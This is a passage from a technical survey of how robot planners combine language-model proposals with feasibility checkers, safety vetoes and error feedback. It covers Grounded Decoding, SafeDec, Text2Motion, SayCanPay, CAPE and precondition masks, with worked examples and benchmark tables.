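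Grounded Decoding reports that the vision model worked best when its influence was limited, so the language model was prompted to turn grounding on with an opening bracket and off with a closing one. For example, it would write that it will bring the "[pepsi]" and the "[apple]", with grounding applied only inside the brackets. In this version, the proposer therefore controlled when the checker could affect the text. SayCan's usual scoring then produced the plan.

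Grounded Decoding and plain SayCan performed equally well on instructions that named the object, with 85% of plans correct and 57% of executions successful. On ambiguous instructions such as "bring me a fruit", Grounded Decoding raised the share of correct plans from 33% to 58% and of successful executions from 25% to 44%. The appendix lists only seven unambiguous and ten ambiguous instructions, so these differences are based on very few cases.

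A separate comparison measured how many tokens each method processed. SayCan succeeded 64% of the time, beam search 60% and greedy search 50%. But SayCan processed 113.7 times as many tokens as greedy search, because it scores every skill on its list, while beam search processed 4.3 times as many. For a robot with thousands of possible commands, reducing the tokens by a factor of roughly 26 looks worth a drop of four percentage points in success rate, but it isn't worth it if the list is short.

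### Why beam search usually helps

The grounding score for an unfinished command has to stay high as long as the robot could carry out some completion of it. Huang and colleagues explain that "pick up" should score high if the robot can pick up anything at all, and that the score should fall only when the command names an object the robot cannot pick up. By then, greedy search has already chosen the earlier words and cannot revise them.

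Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the request is to stack blocks and the green block is stuck under another one. The language model gives "green" a probability of 0.6 and "red" 0.4. Both words get a grounding score of 0.9, "green" because the arm could still lift a green bowl. Greedy search takes "green", whose combined score is 0.54 against 0.36 for "red". The next word is almost certainly "block", which gets a grounding score of 0.05 after "green" and 0.9 after "red". Beam search has kept both options, so it chooses "red block", which scores about 0.32 against 0.03 for "green block".

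Beam search did better than greedy search on 12 of the 20 tabletop tasks, equally well on four and worse on four. Three of those last four were the tasks with a safety score, where beam search succeeded in 51 of 60 episodes compared with 55 for greedy search. That difference could easily be chance. Beam search may also have had little to gain on these tasks, because a hazardous word triggers the penalty as soon as it appears.

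When a search compares complete commands, the published formula also repeats a penalty at each later token, because the grounding score at every token covers the whole command so far. In "pick up the knife and place it on the brown box", eight of the eleven words come at or after "knife", so with one token per word the command carries ε⁸. Placing a plum on the red box carries only ε², because "red" is the second-to-last word. A preferred object named in the same position as the knife gets an advantage of 5⁸, or 390,625 to one, instead of five to one. The strength of a rule therefore depends on English word order, which the designers presumably did not intend.

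### Finite and absolute terms since 2025

Recent systems offer both soft scores and hard vetoes for safety. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) applies both to navigation policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into a series of movements. Its safety rules are written in Signal Temporal Logic, which determines whether a path satisfies a rule and also measures *robustness*, the margin by which the path satisfies or breaks it.

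In the hard version, the program sets the raw score (logit) of a violating movement to minus infinity, so its probability is exactly zero. In the soft version, it adds β × exp(α × r) to each movement's logit, where r is the robustness and the designer chooses α and β. The addition raises the logits of safe movements more, but never lowers the logit of an unsafe one. If the best safe movement only just satisfies the rule, its r is near 0 and the addition is about β. The formula then favours it over even the most serious violation by a factor of at most about e^β, or 148 if β is 5. If all movements have the same robustness, the addition cancels, as ε does.

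Kapoor and colleagues give a good reason for accepting this. The program uses an approximate model to predict where each movement will lead, so a movement that looks slightly unsafe may be safe. A soft score leaves it available as a fallback. The public summary of *SafeDec* describes the strict version as very reliable on safety but sometimes worse at completing tasks. The argument is much stronger for a slightly mispredicted distance than for a rule about knives, where the word is either in the command or not.

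Soft scores can reduce task success too. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested a soft decoder inspired by SafeDec in six simulated household settings. It cut the average safety cost by 36% to 88% compared with the unmodified policy, but success fell by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points. Their own method, which intervenes only after warning signs such as a repeated failed movement, cut the safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5% and kept success within 2.5 points of the unmodified policy.

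Nguyen and colleagues note that a finite score can make an action unlikely but cannot reduce its probability to exactly zero. Their method adds filters that reject some actions outright. But if the filters reject every alternative, the robot carries out the action that the policy originally sampled, even if an explicit prohibition on that action triggered the check.

Other designs guarantee compliance under stated conditions. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that changes a robot model's action probabilities as little as possible while satisfying a temporal-logic rule. The guarantee holds if the model of the robot's movements is exact and a compliant path exists from the start.

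Among these systems, the closest relative of Grounded Decoding is the planner described in *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It also multiplies the language model's probability for each token by a second factor, which estimates the chance that the finished plan will satisfy the rules. The planner can therefore detect a dead end before the command reaches it. The factor is exactly zero when no valid completion exists. On 100 simulated household tasks, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, completed none without the rules and 47 with them. The share of its plans that the simulator could execute rose from 1% to 100%.

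The rules in Yidou-Weng and colleagues' planner cover formatting, preconditions, goals and the order of actions. When the program can prove that a task is impossible, it drops all of these rules except formatting. A robot asked to load a dishwasher that it cannot open could then receive a correctly formatted plan to put the plates in while the door is closed.

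## Text2Motion: a product of scores with a veto on unreliable estimates

SayCan and Grounded Decoding check a command against what the robot can do now. A robot can pass that check at every step and still fail, because how it carries out one action can make a later one impossible. *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that scores whole sequences of actions before the robot moves. The planner also has an unusual veto that rejects a plan when the checker's own estimates look unreliable.

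### How an early grasp can ruin a later step

The robot arm in these experiments works at a table with a rack, several boxes and a hook. If a box is out of reach, the arm must use the hook to pull it closer. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that grasping the hook in the middle succeeds 99% of the time, but the pull then works only 20% of the time because too little of the hook is free. Grasping it at the end succeeds 90% of the time, and the pull then works 85% of the time. A checker that scores only the next step gives the middle grasp a higher score, and the robot moves the box about 20% of the time. Planning both steps together selects the end grasp and raises this to about 77%.

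SayCan's one-step rule cannot make this choice because its single affordance score for picking up the hook does not depend on what the robot will do with the hook afterwards.

### Multiplying over the whole plan

Text2Motion has four skills: picking, placing, pulling and pushing. Each needs parameters, such as where to grasp an object or how far to pull it. For each skill, the researchers trained *Q-functions*, which estimate the skill's chance of success with given parameters in a given state. They also trained a dynamics model, which predicts where the objects will be afterwards.

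The planner's stated objective multiplies two probabilities:

p(plan and success | instruction, start) = p(plan | instruction, start) × p(success | start, plan)

The first factor is the language model's judgment of the plan as a way to fulfil the instruction. The second is the chance that every step works, which the planner approximates as a product of success estimates:

Q₁(s₁, a₁) × Q₂(s₂, a₂) × … × Q_H(s_H, a_H)

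Here H is the number of steps, s₁ is the starting state, each later s is a state the dynamics models predict, and each a is a set of parameters. An optimizer searches for the parameters that maximize this product. It runs ten rounds, samples 10,000 parameter sequences in each, and centres the next round on the best ten. In the hook example, it would choose the grasp at the end.

Agia (2026) explains in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* why the estimates should be multiplied rather than added. If a plan has nine steps that are certain to work and one that is certain to fail, its success probabilities add up to 9. So do those of a plan with ten steps that each work 90% of the time. But the first plan never succeeds, while the second succeeds about 35% of the time.

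Multiplication also compounds errors. If every estimate in a seven-step plan is 10% too high, the product is almost twice what it should be. On two of the simpler tasks, Agia compared the method with a planner that tested its plans in a simulator. Maximizing the product of estimates succeeded nearly as often and took about one ten-thousandth of the time, so the estimates were good enough for those tasks.

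### Goals first, then plans

Before planning, the language model translates the instruction into goal states that a program can test. For "put one box on the rack", it might list the yellow box on the rack or the blue box on the rack as acceptable outcomes. Lin and colleagues added this step because a plan can score well and still leave the job unfinished. If a user asks the robot to move all the dishes to the sink and there are two, a plan that moves only one may score well because it is plausible and easy.

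The language model then proposes five complete plans. The optimizer chooses parameters for each and predicts the resulting states. The program discards every plan that never reaches a listed goal or that the veto rejects, then returns the remaining plan with the highest estimated chance of success.

If no plan survives, the language model proposes five possible next skills. The program multiplies each skill's language-model score by its success estimate, again discards those that the veto rejects, and adds the highest-scoring remaining skill to the plan. It then predicts the state after that skill and prompts the language model for complete plans from there. The program repeats this process until a plan reaches a goal or the maximum length. During execution, the robot adjusts the parameters of the remaining skills after each step, but it doesn't query the language model for different skills.

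### Vetoing the checker's own doubt

A neural network can give a high value to an action that looks nothing like its training data. The Q-functions were trained on sensible attempts, such as picking up a box, but a language model may propose picking up the table, or placing a dish that the robot isn't holding. Lin and colleagues found that the Q-functions gave some of these proposals high values, so the planner selected them.

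They therefore trained eight Q-functions for each skill. This *ensemble* tends to agree on inputs like the training data, where every network has learned from similar examples, and to disagree elsewhere. The program rejects a skill, and any plan that contains it, if

Var[Q₁(s, a), …, Q₈(s, a)] ≥ ε

where the subscripts now number the eight networks, and ε is a threshold for that skill. The thresholds were 0.10 for picking and pulling, 0.12 for placing and 0.06 for pushing. In this illustration, two attempts to pick something up have the same average estimate:

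| Attempt | Eight estimates | Mean | Variance | Result at ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.003 | Accept |
| Unfamiliar | 0.10, 0.30, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.123 | Reject |

If the planner used only the mean, it would rate the two attempts equally. The veto removes the unfamiliar one, however high the language model scores it.

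SayCan's clamped scores rule out a skill when the checker gives it a very low chance of success, but Text2Motion's veto doesn't. If all eight networks estimate an action's chance of success at 0.02, the estimates have zero variance and the action passes the veto, though its low estimate still reduces the product. The veto can also miss a serious overestimate when nearly all the networks make the same error. If the estimates stay between 0 and 1, their variance cannot exceed m × (1 − m), where m is their mean. At a mean of 0.9 the limit is 0.09, which is too low to trigger the veto for picking.

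To set the thresholds, the team generated 100,000 invalid combinations of state and action for each skill. The variances for these were about ten times as large as for the training data, so a threshold between the two was easy to find. But the test doesn't show how often the veto would reject a workable grasp on an unfamiliar object (a false veto), because it only compares impossible requests with ordinary ones.

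### Where the authority lies at each stage

The planner chooses among complete plans using only their estimated success. The language model has already determined the goals and the five candidates, but its probabilities don't affect this choice. In effect, the planner looks for the easiest way to reach any of the listed goals.

Suppose the user asks for "a drink", and the language model lists holding the coffee and holding the water as acceptable goals. With the scores from the earlier coffee example, the language model scores the coffee much higher, but the plan for the water is far more likely to succeed, so the robot brings the water. This is probably fine for someone who wants any drink. It would be a poor choice if the coffee scored higher because the user always has coffee in the morning, since that preference affects the result only if the goals or the candidate plans reflect it.

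If the user asks for coffee by name, the predicted goals include only the coffee. The program discards the plan to fetch water and picks the coffee plan despite its 5% chance of success, because the published algorithm sets no minimum. The predicted goal works as the proposer's hard veto. The dynamics models don't soften it, because the team trained them only on successful attempts. They predict roughly what would happen if each skill worked, so a plan can pass the goal check even when the robot will almost certainly fail to carry it out.

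The step-by-step search uses both scores. Lin and colleagues found that the language model's raw scores produced a winner-takes-all effect, in which the planner passed over highly feasible skills because of small differences in log-probability. They damped the scores with a coefficient of 0.3. If the coefficient multiplies the log-probabilities, it is the exponent α from the coffee example and would reduce the proposer's ratio from 65 to about 3.5, far below the checker's 18.

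The language model also tended to favour skills that had appeared recently in its prompt, which could trap the search in a cycle of repeated actions. Damping didn't fix this, and the success estimates couldn't break the cycle because the repeated actions were all feasible.

### Results on the table

The main experiments used six simulated tasks, each with ten random arrangements of objects. The language models were Codex and text-davinci-003, two OpenAI models from 2022 that are now outdated. Lin and colleagues report a success rate of 82% for Text2Motion and 13% for earlier language-based planners, represented by versions of SayCan and Inner Monologue.

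On two long tasks whose instructions largely spelled out the steps, these earlier methods succeeded at most 20% of the time, although they completed 50% to 80% of the subgoals. An earlier placement or grasp would block the remaining steps. Unlike Text2Motion, these methods could choose a new skill after a failure, which gave them an advantage.

Three of the tasks had *partial affordance perception*, meaning the scene description didn't reveal everything the robot could do. For example, it didn't state whether a box was within reach, so the language model couldn't determine whether the robot needed the hook. Asking only for complete plans produced no acceptable plan 80% of the time on these tasks. It succeeded on 10% of attempts at one task and never at the other two. Step-by-step search found a plan more than 90% of the time and succeeded in 40% to 60% of attempts. Combining the two methods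 led to fewer planning and execution failures than step-by-step search alone. A modern language model would probably propose better complete plans, but it still couldn't determine a box's distance if the description omitted it.

Looking ahead probably accounts for most of the gap between 82% and 13%. The baselines used the same skills and the same rejection rule, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the veto. Goal prediction explains a smaller part. In a separate comparison of 120 runs, it raised the success rate of step-by-step search by 10% over SayCan's method of scoring a "stop" skill.

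Agia provides better evidence about vetoing uncertain estimates, from an earlier planner that used the same product of scores but measured uncertainty differently. On a task with familiar objects, the planner succeeded 97% of the time without the uncertainty filter and slightly less often with it. The filter greatly improved success on a packing task where some objects were stacked, tipped over or behind the robot, in positions the skills had never encountered in training. The small loss on the first task may have occurred because the filter always removed a fixed number of the most uncertain plans, even when every plan was familiar.

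### SayCanPay: adding a score for progress

*SayCanPay* (Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt, 2023) looks ahead differently. It multiplies three scores for each action: the language model's probability ("Say"), a feasibility score ("Can") and an estimated payoff ("Pay"). The payoff model learns from expert plans in which the last action is worth 1 and each earlier action is worth a fixed fraction of the one after it. Actions from other plans are worth 0. In one example, an agent could pick up either a key or a ball, and the ball had the higher payoff score because it led to the goal sooner.

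Like Grounded Decoding, the planner can use beam search, but over whole actions instead of tokens. The search keeps the three partial plans with the highest accumulated score, adjusted for length.

Training doesn't make the feasibility score a probability, though it looks like one. Each training example combines the expert's next action with two wrong answers, one from another moment in the same plan and one from a different plan. Training raises the expert action's share of the total score. Outputs of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 give the expert's action a share of 90%, and so do outputs of 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001. The training loss is the same in both cases, so a feasible action could score only 0.09.

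This matters little when the planner compares actions at a single step, because a common factor doesn't change which product is largest. But beam search compares plans with different histories, and the factor may differ between them. The wrong answers are also a problem, because an action from another moment in the plan may be feasible now as well. The model then learns to give a low score to an action the robot could perform, only because the expert chose a different one.

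Hazra and colleagues tested two language models from 2023 or earlier, Vicuna and Flan-T5, on 100 problems per environment. The number of successful plans was:

| Environment and model | Say, three plans | Say × Can, one plan | Say × Can, three plans | Say × Can × Pay, three plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, Vicuna | 54 | 48 | 68 | 70 |
| Tower of Hanoi, Flan-T5 | 38 | 39 | 50 | 50 |
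| Blocks in bowls, Vicuna | 52 | 52 | 52 | 56 |
| Blocks in bowls, Flan-T5 | 98 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| BabyAI, Vicuna | 72 | 81 | 94 | 94 |
| BabyAI, Flan-T5 | 1 | 30 | 36 | 30 |
| VirtualHome, Vicuna | 48 | 49 | 52 | 53 |
| VirtualHome, Flan-T5 | 30 | 30 | 41 | 50 |

With three plans, the feasibility score raised the average from 49 to 61, and the payoff score added only one or two more. The payoff score was more useful for finding short plans. In a separate test, it raised the average number of successful plans as short as the expert's from about 44 to 49.

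SayCanPay's feasibility score could also make planning much worse. On the blocks task with unfamiliar colours and more blocks, Flan-T5 alone produced 96 successful plans with beam search. Multiplying by the feasibility score cut that to 22. Hazra and colleagues suggest that their learned models didn't generalize. SayCanPay has no test for unfamiliar inputs, so the feasibility score kept its full weight even where it was unreliable and Flan-T5 was nearly always right. A veto like Text2Motion's might not have helped much, because it discards the action rather than the bad estimate. Ignoring the feasibility score in doubtful cases would have preserved Flan-T5's good plans.

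### Re-ranking the output of robot foundation models

Text2Motion's skills each perform one short movement, whereas robot foundation models (also called vision-language-action models) turn camera images and an instruction directly into a stream of movements. Agia lists planning over these models as an open problem. Meanwhile, researchers have used value estimates on a smaller scale, to choose which of several movements the robot makes next.

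One example is V-GPS. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, a foundation model generates several short sequences of movements, a value function ranks them, and the robot executes the highest-ranked one. Text2Motion applies the same rule to complete plans, with the checker choosing among candidates that the proposer generates.

The number of samples then determines how authority is divided between the model and the checker. A movement that the model generates 1% of the time has a 2% chance of appearing among two samples, an 8% chance among eight and a 63% chance among 100. With more samples, the checker can override stronger preferences of the model, but it also has more chances to pick a movement it overrates. *RoboMonkey* (2025) reports that errors fall steadily as the number of samples grows, but this assumes an oracle that always identifies the best sample,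 which a real checker is not guaranteed to do.

Some gains are possible with only two samples. The method in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) generates two candidates and executes the one with the higher predicted chance of success. Picking one of the two at random is statistically the same as generating only one, so any improvement over generating only one must come from the checker.

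Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto (2026), in *Verify, Act, Distill*, generated eight candidates with SmolVLA, a small foundation model whose training they had stopped early. On 40 simulated tasks, the checker's scores raised the success rate from 54.1% to 76.4%. The robot executed an average of all eight candidates rather than the top one, with much more weight on those that scored higher, so even a poor candidate had a little influence. An average of similar movements is usually safe, but if half the candidates pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average may hit it.

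As in SayCanPay, the checker was trained to rank. It gives higher scores to movements close to those in successful recordings, so its score isn't an estimate of the chance of success. The researchers then trained the foundation model on the averaged movements from successful runs. The retrained model succeeded 70.6% of the time without the checker and 82.3% with it. This kind of training reduces disagreement because the proposer learns to produce movements the checker scores highly, but it also learns any mistakes that didn't cause a run to fail. With the checker on, results on ten of the 40 tasks were worse after retraining.

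Other designs give the checker a larger or smaller role. The reward model in *RoVer* (2025) scores candidates and suggests a direction for improving them, so it does some of the proposing. The planner in *V-VLAPS* (2026) adds a learned value to the score that guides its search, while the foundation model still supplies the proposals.

### Doubt as a score and as a veto

Selecting the best candidate always gives the robot something to do, even when every candidate is bad. Hiratsuka and colleagues mention BOKBO, a 2026 method that can switch from selecting candidates to rejecting them, depending on their quality. They also mention TACO, which treats unfamiliar actions more softly. According to *DiVeR* (2026), TACO prefers candidates that its training data covers well. It therefore ranks an unusual movement below a familiar one, but the robot can still execute the unusual movement if the alternatives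 are even less familiar.

The closest successor to Text2Motion's veto is in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025). It also measures disagreement within an ensemble, but it sets the threshold by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to limit the rate of a chosen kind of error. This improves on picking a value that separates two histograms. The limit holds only if the robot later encounters situations like those examples, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that a safety filter can break this condition, because when it intervenes, the robot makes recovery movements that the examples may not include.

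A stricter threshold can also block safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines filters that work from a compressed internal representation of the camera images. If a safe and an unsafe situation look alike in that representation, a filter that rarely accepts failures must also refuse safe actions, whatever its threshold. Of the three designs compared, the one with a separate network trained only on safety labels refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

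*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes keeping learned estimates out of the final veto. A learned model ranks the candidate actions, and fixed rules for each type of robot determine which are allowed, whatever their rank. Only the rules carry a guarantee, because they contain no learned parameters. Text2Motion has no such layer, so an action that all eight networks wrongly rate as safe goes ahead.

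## CAPE: refusing an action and saying why

Text2Motion discards a rejected plan without giving the language model a reason. In *CAPE* (Corrective Actions from Precondition Errors), by Sundara Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022), a rule checks each action the model proposes. If the action fails the check, the robot doesn't carry it out, and the program re-prompts the model with the error so that it can propose a corrective step.

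### Tea in a closed cupboard

The language model writes the next step in ordinary words. A smaller model that compares sentence meanings matches that step to the robot's most similar skill. The program then checks the skill's preconditions against the current state of the room. The language model sees neither the list of skills nor the preconditions, so it has to infer what went wrong from the error message and the plan so far.

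Suppose a user asks for tea, the tea is in a closed cupboard, and the robot is across the room. This illustration uses error types from the paper's appendix:

| Proposed step | Result | Message to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Grab tea | Refused | I cannot grab the tea because it is inside a closed cupboard |
| Open cupboard | Refused | I cannot open the cupboard because I am not close to it |
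| Walk to cupboard | Accepted | None |
| Open cupboard | Accepted | None |
| Grab tea | Accepted | None |

After each message, the prompt continues with "A correct step would be to", and the language model completes the sentence. The program checks the correction like any other step, so it also refuses the first attempt to open the cupboard.

In this kitchen, a mask would instead remove "grab tea" from the options, and the robot would take the permitted step that the language model scores highest. That might be finding the kettle, because nothing in the prompt mentions a closed cupboard. An error message changes the language model's scores. Sundara Raman and colleagues show an example in which the message shifts probability towards steps that solve the problem. In the coffee example, a message that the cup is out of reach could prompt the model to propose moving closer, whereas the veto alone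 led the robot to bring water.

The checker therefore allows or refuses each step, and the language model proposes an alternative when a step is refused. The system looks for a plausible sequence of permitted steps, but nothing tests whether a correction still serves the request. In one published plan for boiling water, the robot switches on the stove and tries to put a pot on it. The checker refuses because the robot isn't holding the pot. The model's correction is to find the pot, which the robot had already done in step two, and the plan ends with the stove on and no pot on it.

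The method also needs someone to write the preconditions, and it assumes that every permitted skill works when the robot tries it. Logeswaran, Sohn and colleagues address the first problem in *Code Models are Zero-shot Precondition Reasoners* by using language models trained on code to extract preconditions from recorded demonstrations.

### The comparison with SayCan

Sundara Raman and colleagues tested 100 household tasks in seven scenes of VirtualHome, a simulated home, for 700 runs in total. They also ran six tasks in two rooms with Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm. The language models came from OpenAI's davinci-instruct line, which is long outdated.

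Five people judged whether each plan would accomplish its task. They saw only the steps before the first one that the robot could not execute. The other measures were:

- **Executable plans:** the share of plans in which every step met its preconditions
- **Executable steps:** the average share of steps that did
- **State match:** how closely the final state of the room matched the result of a human-written plan
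- **Overlap:** the longest common subsequence with the human-written plan

"Next-best action" is a baseline that tries the language model's other candidates, without any error message, until one is executable or the candidates run out. The results in VirtualHome were:

| Method | Correct | Executable plans | Executable steps | State match | Overlap | Steps | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
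| No feedback | 38.15% | 72.52% | 87.72% | 95.54% | 20.80 | 7.21 | n/a |
| Next-best action | 38.89% | 76.43% | 75.24% | 95.65% | 23.45 | 6.87 | 7.67 |
| SayCan, perfect checker | 28.89% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 94.17% | 22.98 | 7.56 | n/a |
| SayCan, 6% flipped | 22.59% | 97.33% | 99.89% | 94.68% | 19.43 | 5.97 | n/a |
| CAPE, "Task Failed" only | 41.11% | 97.57% | 90.46% | 95.49% | 23.79 | 7.68 | 1.08 |
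| CAPE, failed action named | 42.22% | 97.86% | 90.05% | 95.64% | 23.20 | 7.48 | 0.93 |
| CAPE, reason given | 42.59% | 98.29% | 91.69% | 95.69% | 23.48 | 8.16 | 0.72 |
| CAPE, reason and examples | 47.04% | 98.57% | 92.29% | 96.05% | 24.20 | 8.69 | 0.89 |
| CAPE, reason, examples and product score | 49.63% | 96.29% | 90.93% | 96.29% | 23.47 | 9.35 | 1.82 |

The examples are three earlier errors with their corrections. The product score changes how the program matches the model's words to a skill. By default, the program adds the similarity in meaning to a weighted average of the token log-probabilities. With the product score, it converts the average log-probability back into a probability and multiplies that by the similarity.

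On the Spot robot, the results were:

| Method | Correct | Executable plans | Executable steps | State match | Overlap | Steps | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 16.67% | 41.64% | 56.46% | 66.03% | 26.77 | 2.40 | n/a |
| Next-best action | 13.33% | 75.00% | 47.98% | 67.33% | 32.92 | 4.60 | 13.19 |
| SayCan, perfect checker | 28.33% | 83.33% | 83.33% | 68.02% | 41.13 | 6.80 | n/a |
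| SayCan, 6% flipped | 16.67% | 66.67% | 79.13% | 67.54% | 38.36 | 6.80 | n/a |
| CAPE, "Task Failed" only | 18.33% | 75.00% | 43.05% | 66.02% | 32.45 | 3.04 | 2.25 |
| CAPE, reason given | 31.67% | 100.00% | 79.69% | 69.18% | 48.12 | 6.30 | 1.91 |
| CAPE, reason and examples | 45.00% | 100.00% | 81.36% | 77.91% | 65.07 | 11.70 | 2.91 |
| CAPE, reason, examples and product score | 50.00% | 100.00% | 80.70% | 77.40% | 69.77 | 11.30 | 2.90 |

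The paper's abstract reports a 76.49% improvement over SayCan on the robot. This is a relative figure; the absolute difference is 21.67 percentage points. The result comes from only 12 runs per method, and the judges often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement was 0.12 for the best version of CAPE and 0.26 for SayCan with a perfect checker.

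The VirtualHome result is stronger, but the sample is smaller than 700 runs suggests. Every published figure for correct VirtualHome plans is a multiple of 1/270. With five judgments per plan, that would mean 54 judged plans per method. The best version of CAPE also had worked examples of corrections, which SayCan lacked. Without those examples or the product score, CAPE's lead over SayCan falls from about 21 points to about 14.

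### How much the reason helps

Most of that 14-point lead doesn't depend on giving the reason. In VirtualHome, the message "Task Failed" alone gave 41.11% correct plans, and a full explanation raised this only to 42.59%. On the robot, the explanation helped more, raising correct plans from 18.33% to 31.67%.

Explanations had a clearer effect on individual errors. Sundara Raman and colleagues counted an error as resolved if the plan advanced at least one step before the next error. From their counts in VirtualHome, the model resolved 26% of errors after "Task Failed", 33% when the message named the failed action, 42% when it gave the reason, and 64% when examples were added as well. Trying the next-best action resolved 4%. A reason helps the model get past the immediate error but doesn't necessarily make the whole plan correct.

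With a perfect checker, SayCan produced only executable plans in VirtualHome, yet people judged fewer of them correct than plans written without feedback. Sundara Raman and colleagues explain that the actions that would have removed an obstacle scored too low, so SayCan often chose permitted actions that did nothing to remove it.

The version of SayCan tested in the CAPE paper may have made this worse. VirtualHome has more than 50,000 combinations of action and object, too many to score at every step. The language model therefore wrote a draft step, and the program scored only the 500 most similar combinations and up to 1,000 others involving the same object. If the draft was "grab tea", "open cupboard" might not be scored. This cannot be the whole explanation, since SayCan also did worse than the best versions of CAPE on the robot, which had only 14 types of skill.

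### Where the 6% comes from

Sundara Raman and colleagues imitated a learned checker by flipping each of the perfect checker's answers with 6% probability. They based the rate on SayCan's results, where 16% of plans failed and affordances accounted for 35% of the errors. Multiplying the two gives 5.6%, which they rounded up.

But 5.6% is a share of whole plans, and they applied it to individual judgments. An average plan by SayCan with a perfect checker had about 7.6 steps. If each step independently had a 6% chance of a false veto on the best action, about 37% of such plans would have at least one. An error rate of about 0.8% per step would affect 5.6% of them. SayCan's checker may have made many more errors than that without spoiling a plan, so we can't calculate its rate of individual errors from these figures.

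The errors of a learned checker also tend to follow a pattern. If it has trouble seeing glass, it may refuse every glass in the kitchen at every step, whereas independent flips are scattered over unrelated actions. If the program redraws the flips at each step, a glass it wrongly refuses now will probably be allowed at the next. A learned checker can also be slightly wrong, giving 0.4 instead of 0.6, and the product rule may still choose the right action, but a flip from 1 to 0 rules that action out.

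So the 6% version isn't a fair model of a learned checker, although it tests how well the planner tolerates scattered errors. In VirtualHome, the flips cut correct plans from 28.89% to 22.59%, but 97.33% of plans remained executable. False vetoes probably caused most of this drop in correct plans. Even with no feedback, 72.52% of plans contained no impossible step, so the language model's preferred action was usually possible and a flip would usually remove a good option.

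### When the checker can answer only 0 or 1

SayCan with a perfect checker is no longer a test of soft scoring, because the checker only answers yes or no. With any such checker, the product rule chooses the same action as a mask, and neither can choose an action that the checker wrongly rejects.

The mask and the product rule differ only when the checker refuses every action. The mask then leaves no actions to choose from, while the product rule gives every action a score of zero. Under the product rule, a program that always executes a top-scoring action would then attempt something impossible.

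Song, Sadler and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test in *LLM-Planner*, comparing SayCan with their own planner on ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks. They lacked the resources to train a value function, so they built an oracle from the simulator's true object data and limited SayCan's skills to objects that were present. They call this an unfair advantage for SayCan. SayCan still did worse, completing 9.88% of tasks in unfamiliar homes, compared with 15.36% for LLM-Planner. In familiar homes, the figures were 12.30% and 16.45%.

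Song and colleagues don't give the range of the oracle's scores, but a function built from true object data probably returns only 0 or 1. LLM-Planner, the method presented as an alternative to SayCan, instead has a soft preference for visible objects. It adds a small bonus to the logits of allowed words. At the published setting of 0.1, this multiplies a word's odds against a word without the bonus by about 1.11.

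In *Semantic Skill Grounding for Embodied Instruction-Following in Cross-Domain Environments*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2024) also gave SayCan an oracle, following LLM-Planner. Their main text describes SayCan's affordance function as learned, but the appendix describes one built from true object data. Only 60% to 69% of the skills SayCan planned were executable, so the oracle probably didn't cover every precondition. Their own planner, SemGro, succeeded about 25 percentage points more often on average. SemGro develops the same idea as CAPE. A critic explains each refusal, and the language model then breaks the refused skill into smaller steps.

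These baselines are named after SayCan, but they largely test a veto that gives no reason. They are useful evidence that removing impossible actions isn't enough to produce a good plan. They provide little evidence about whether a robot should weigh a 30% chance of success against a 60% chance, because their oracle returns only 0 or 1.

### A product with a logarithm in it

The paper describes SayCan's score as the product of an action's log-probability and its affordance, and the version that Sundara Raman and colleagues published in 2024 keeps this wording. Taken literally, the formula would favour impossible actions. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so a smaller affordance score would make the product higher.

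In the coffee example, suppose the coffee is impossible and its affordance score is 0. Using natural logarithms:

- Coffee: log(0.98) × 0 = 0
- Water: log(0.015) × 0.90 ≈ −3.8

The impossible coffee wins. The correct form adds the logarithms, which gives the same ranking as multiplying the probabilities:

log L(a) + log C(a)

The coffee's score is now minus infinity, because the logarithm approaches minus infinity as the affordance score approaches 0. The water scores about −4.3 and wins.

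This calculation follows the paper's wording, and only the source code would show what the program computed. The results strongly suggest that it didn't use the literal formula. Under that formula, any impossible action would beat every possible one with a language-model score below 1, yet all of SayCan's VirtualHome plans with a perfect checker were executable. The researchers may have multiplied ordinary probabilities, or removed the impossible actions first and ranked the rest by log-probability. Both methods choose the same action when the checker outputs only 0 or 1. Ahn and colleagues multiply ordinary probabilities in the original SayCan, and their website displays the two probabilities beside the combined score.

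## Planning rules as masks: removing impossible actions before the model chooses

CAPE lets the language model propose an impossible step and then refuses it. A program can also check preconditions before the model chooses, and let the model write only the actions that are possible. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a household agent that combines such a mask with a search through possible plans.

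### From preconditions to permitted words

The agent's planner keeps a list of facts that it takes to be true, such as that a wineglass is on the table, the dishwasher is closed and the robot's hand is empty. For each action, a PDDL description gives the preconditions, the facts that the action adds and the facts that it deletes. If s is the current list, the possible actions are those whose preconditions are all in s:

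A(s) = {a : pre(a) ⊆ s}

After the language model writes an action, the program deletes the facts that the action makes false, adds those it makes true, and works out the possible actions again. At the start, the model can write that the robot walks to the wineglass, but not that it puts the glass in the dishwasher, because the robot would have to be holding the glass next to an open dishwasher. A rule about the order of past events would need either a temporal-logic monitor or an added fact that records the past.

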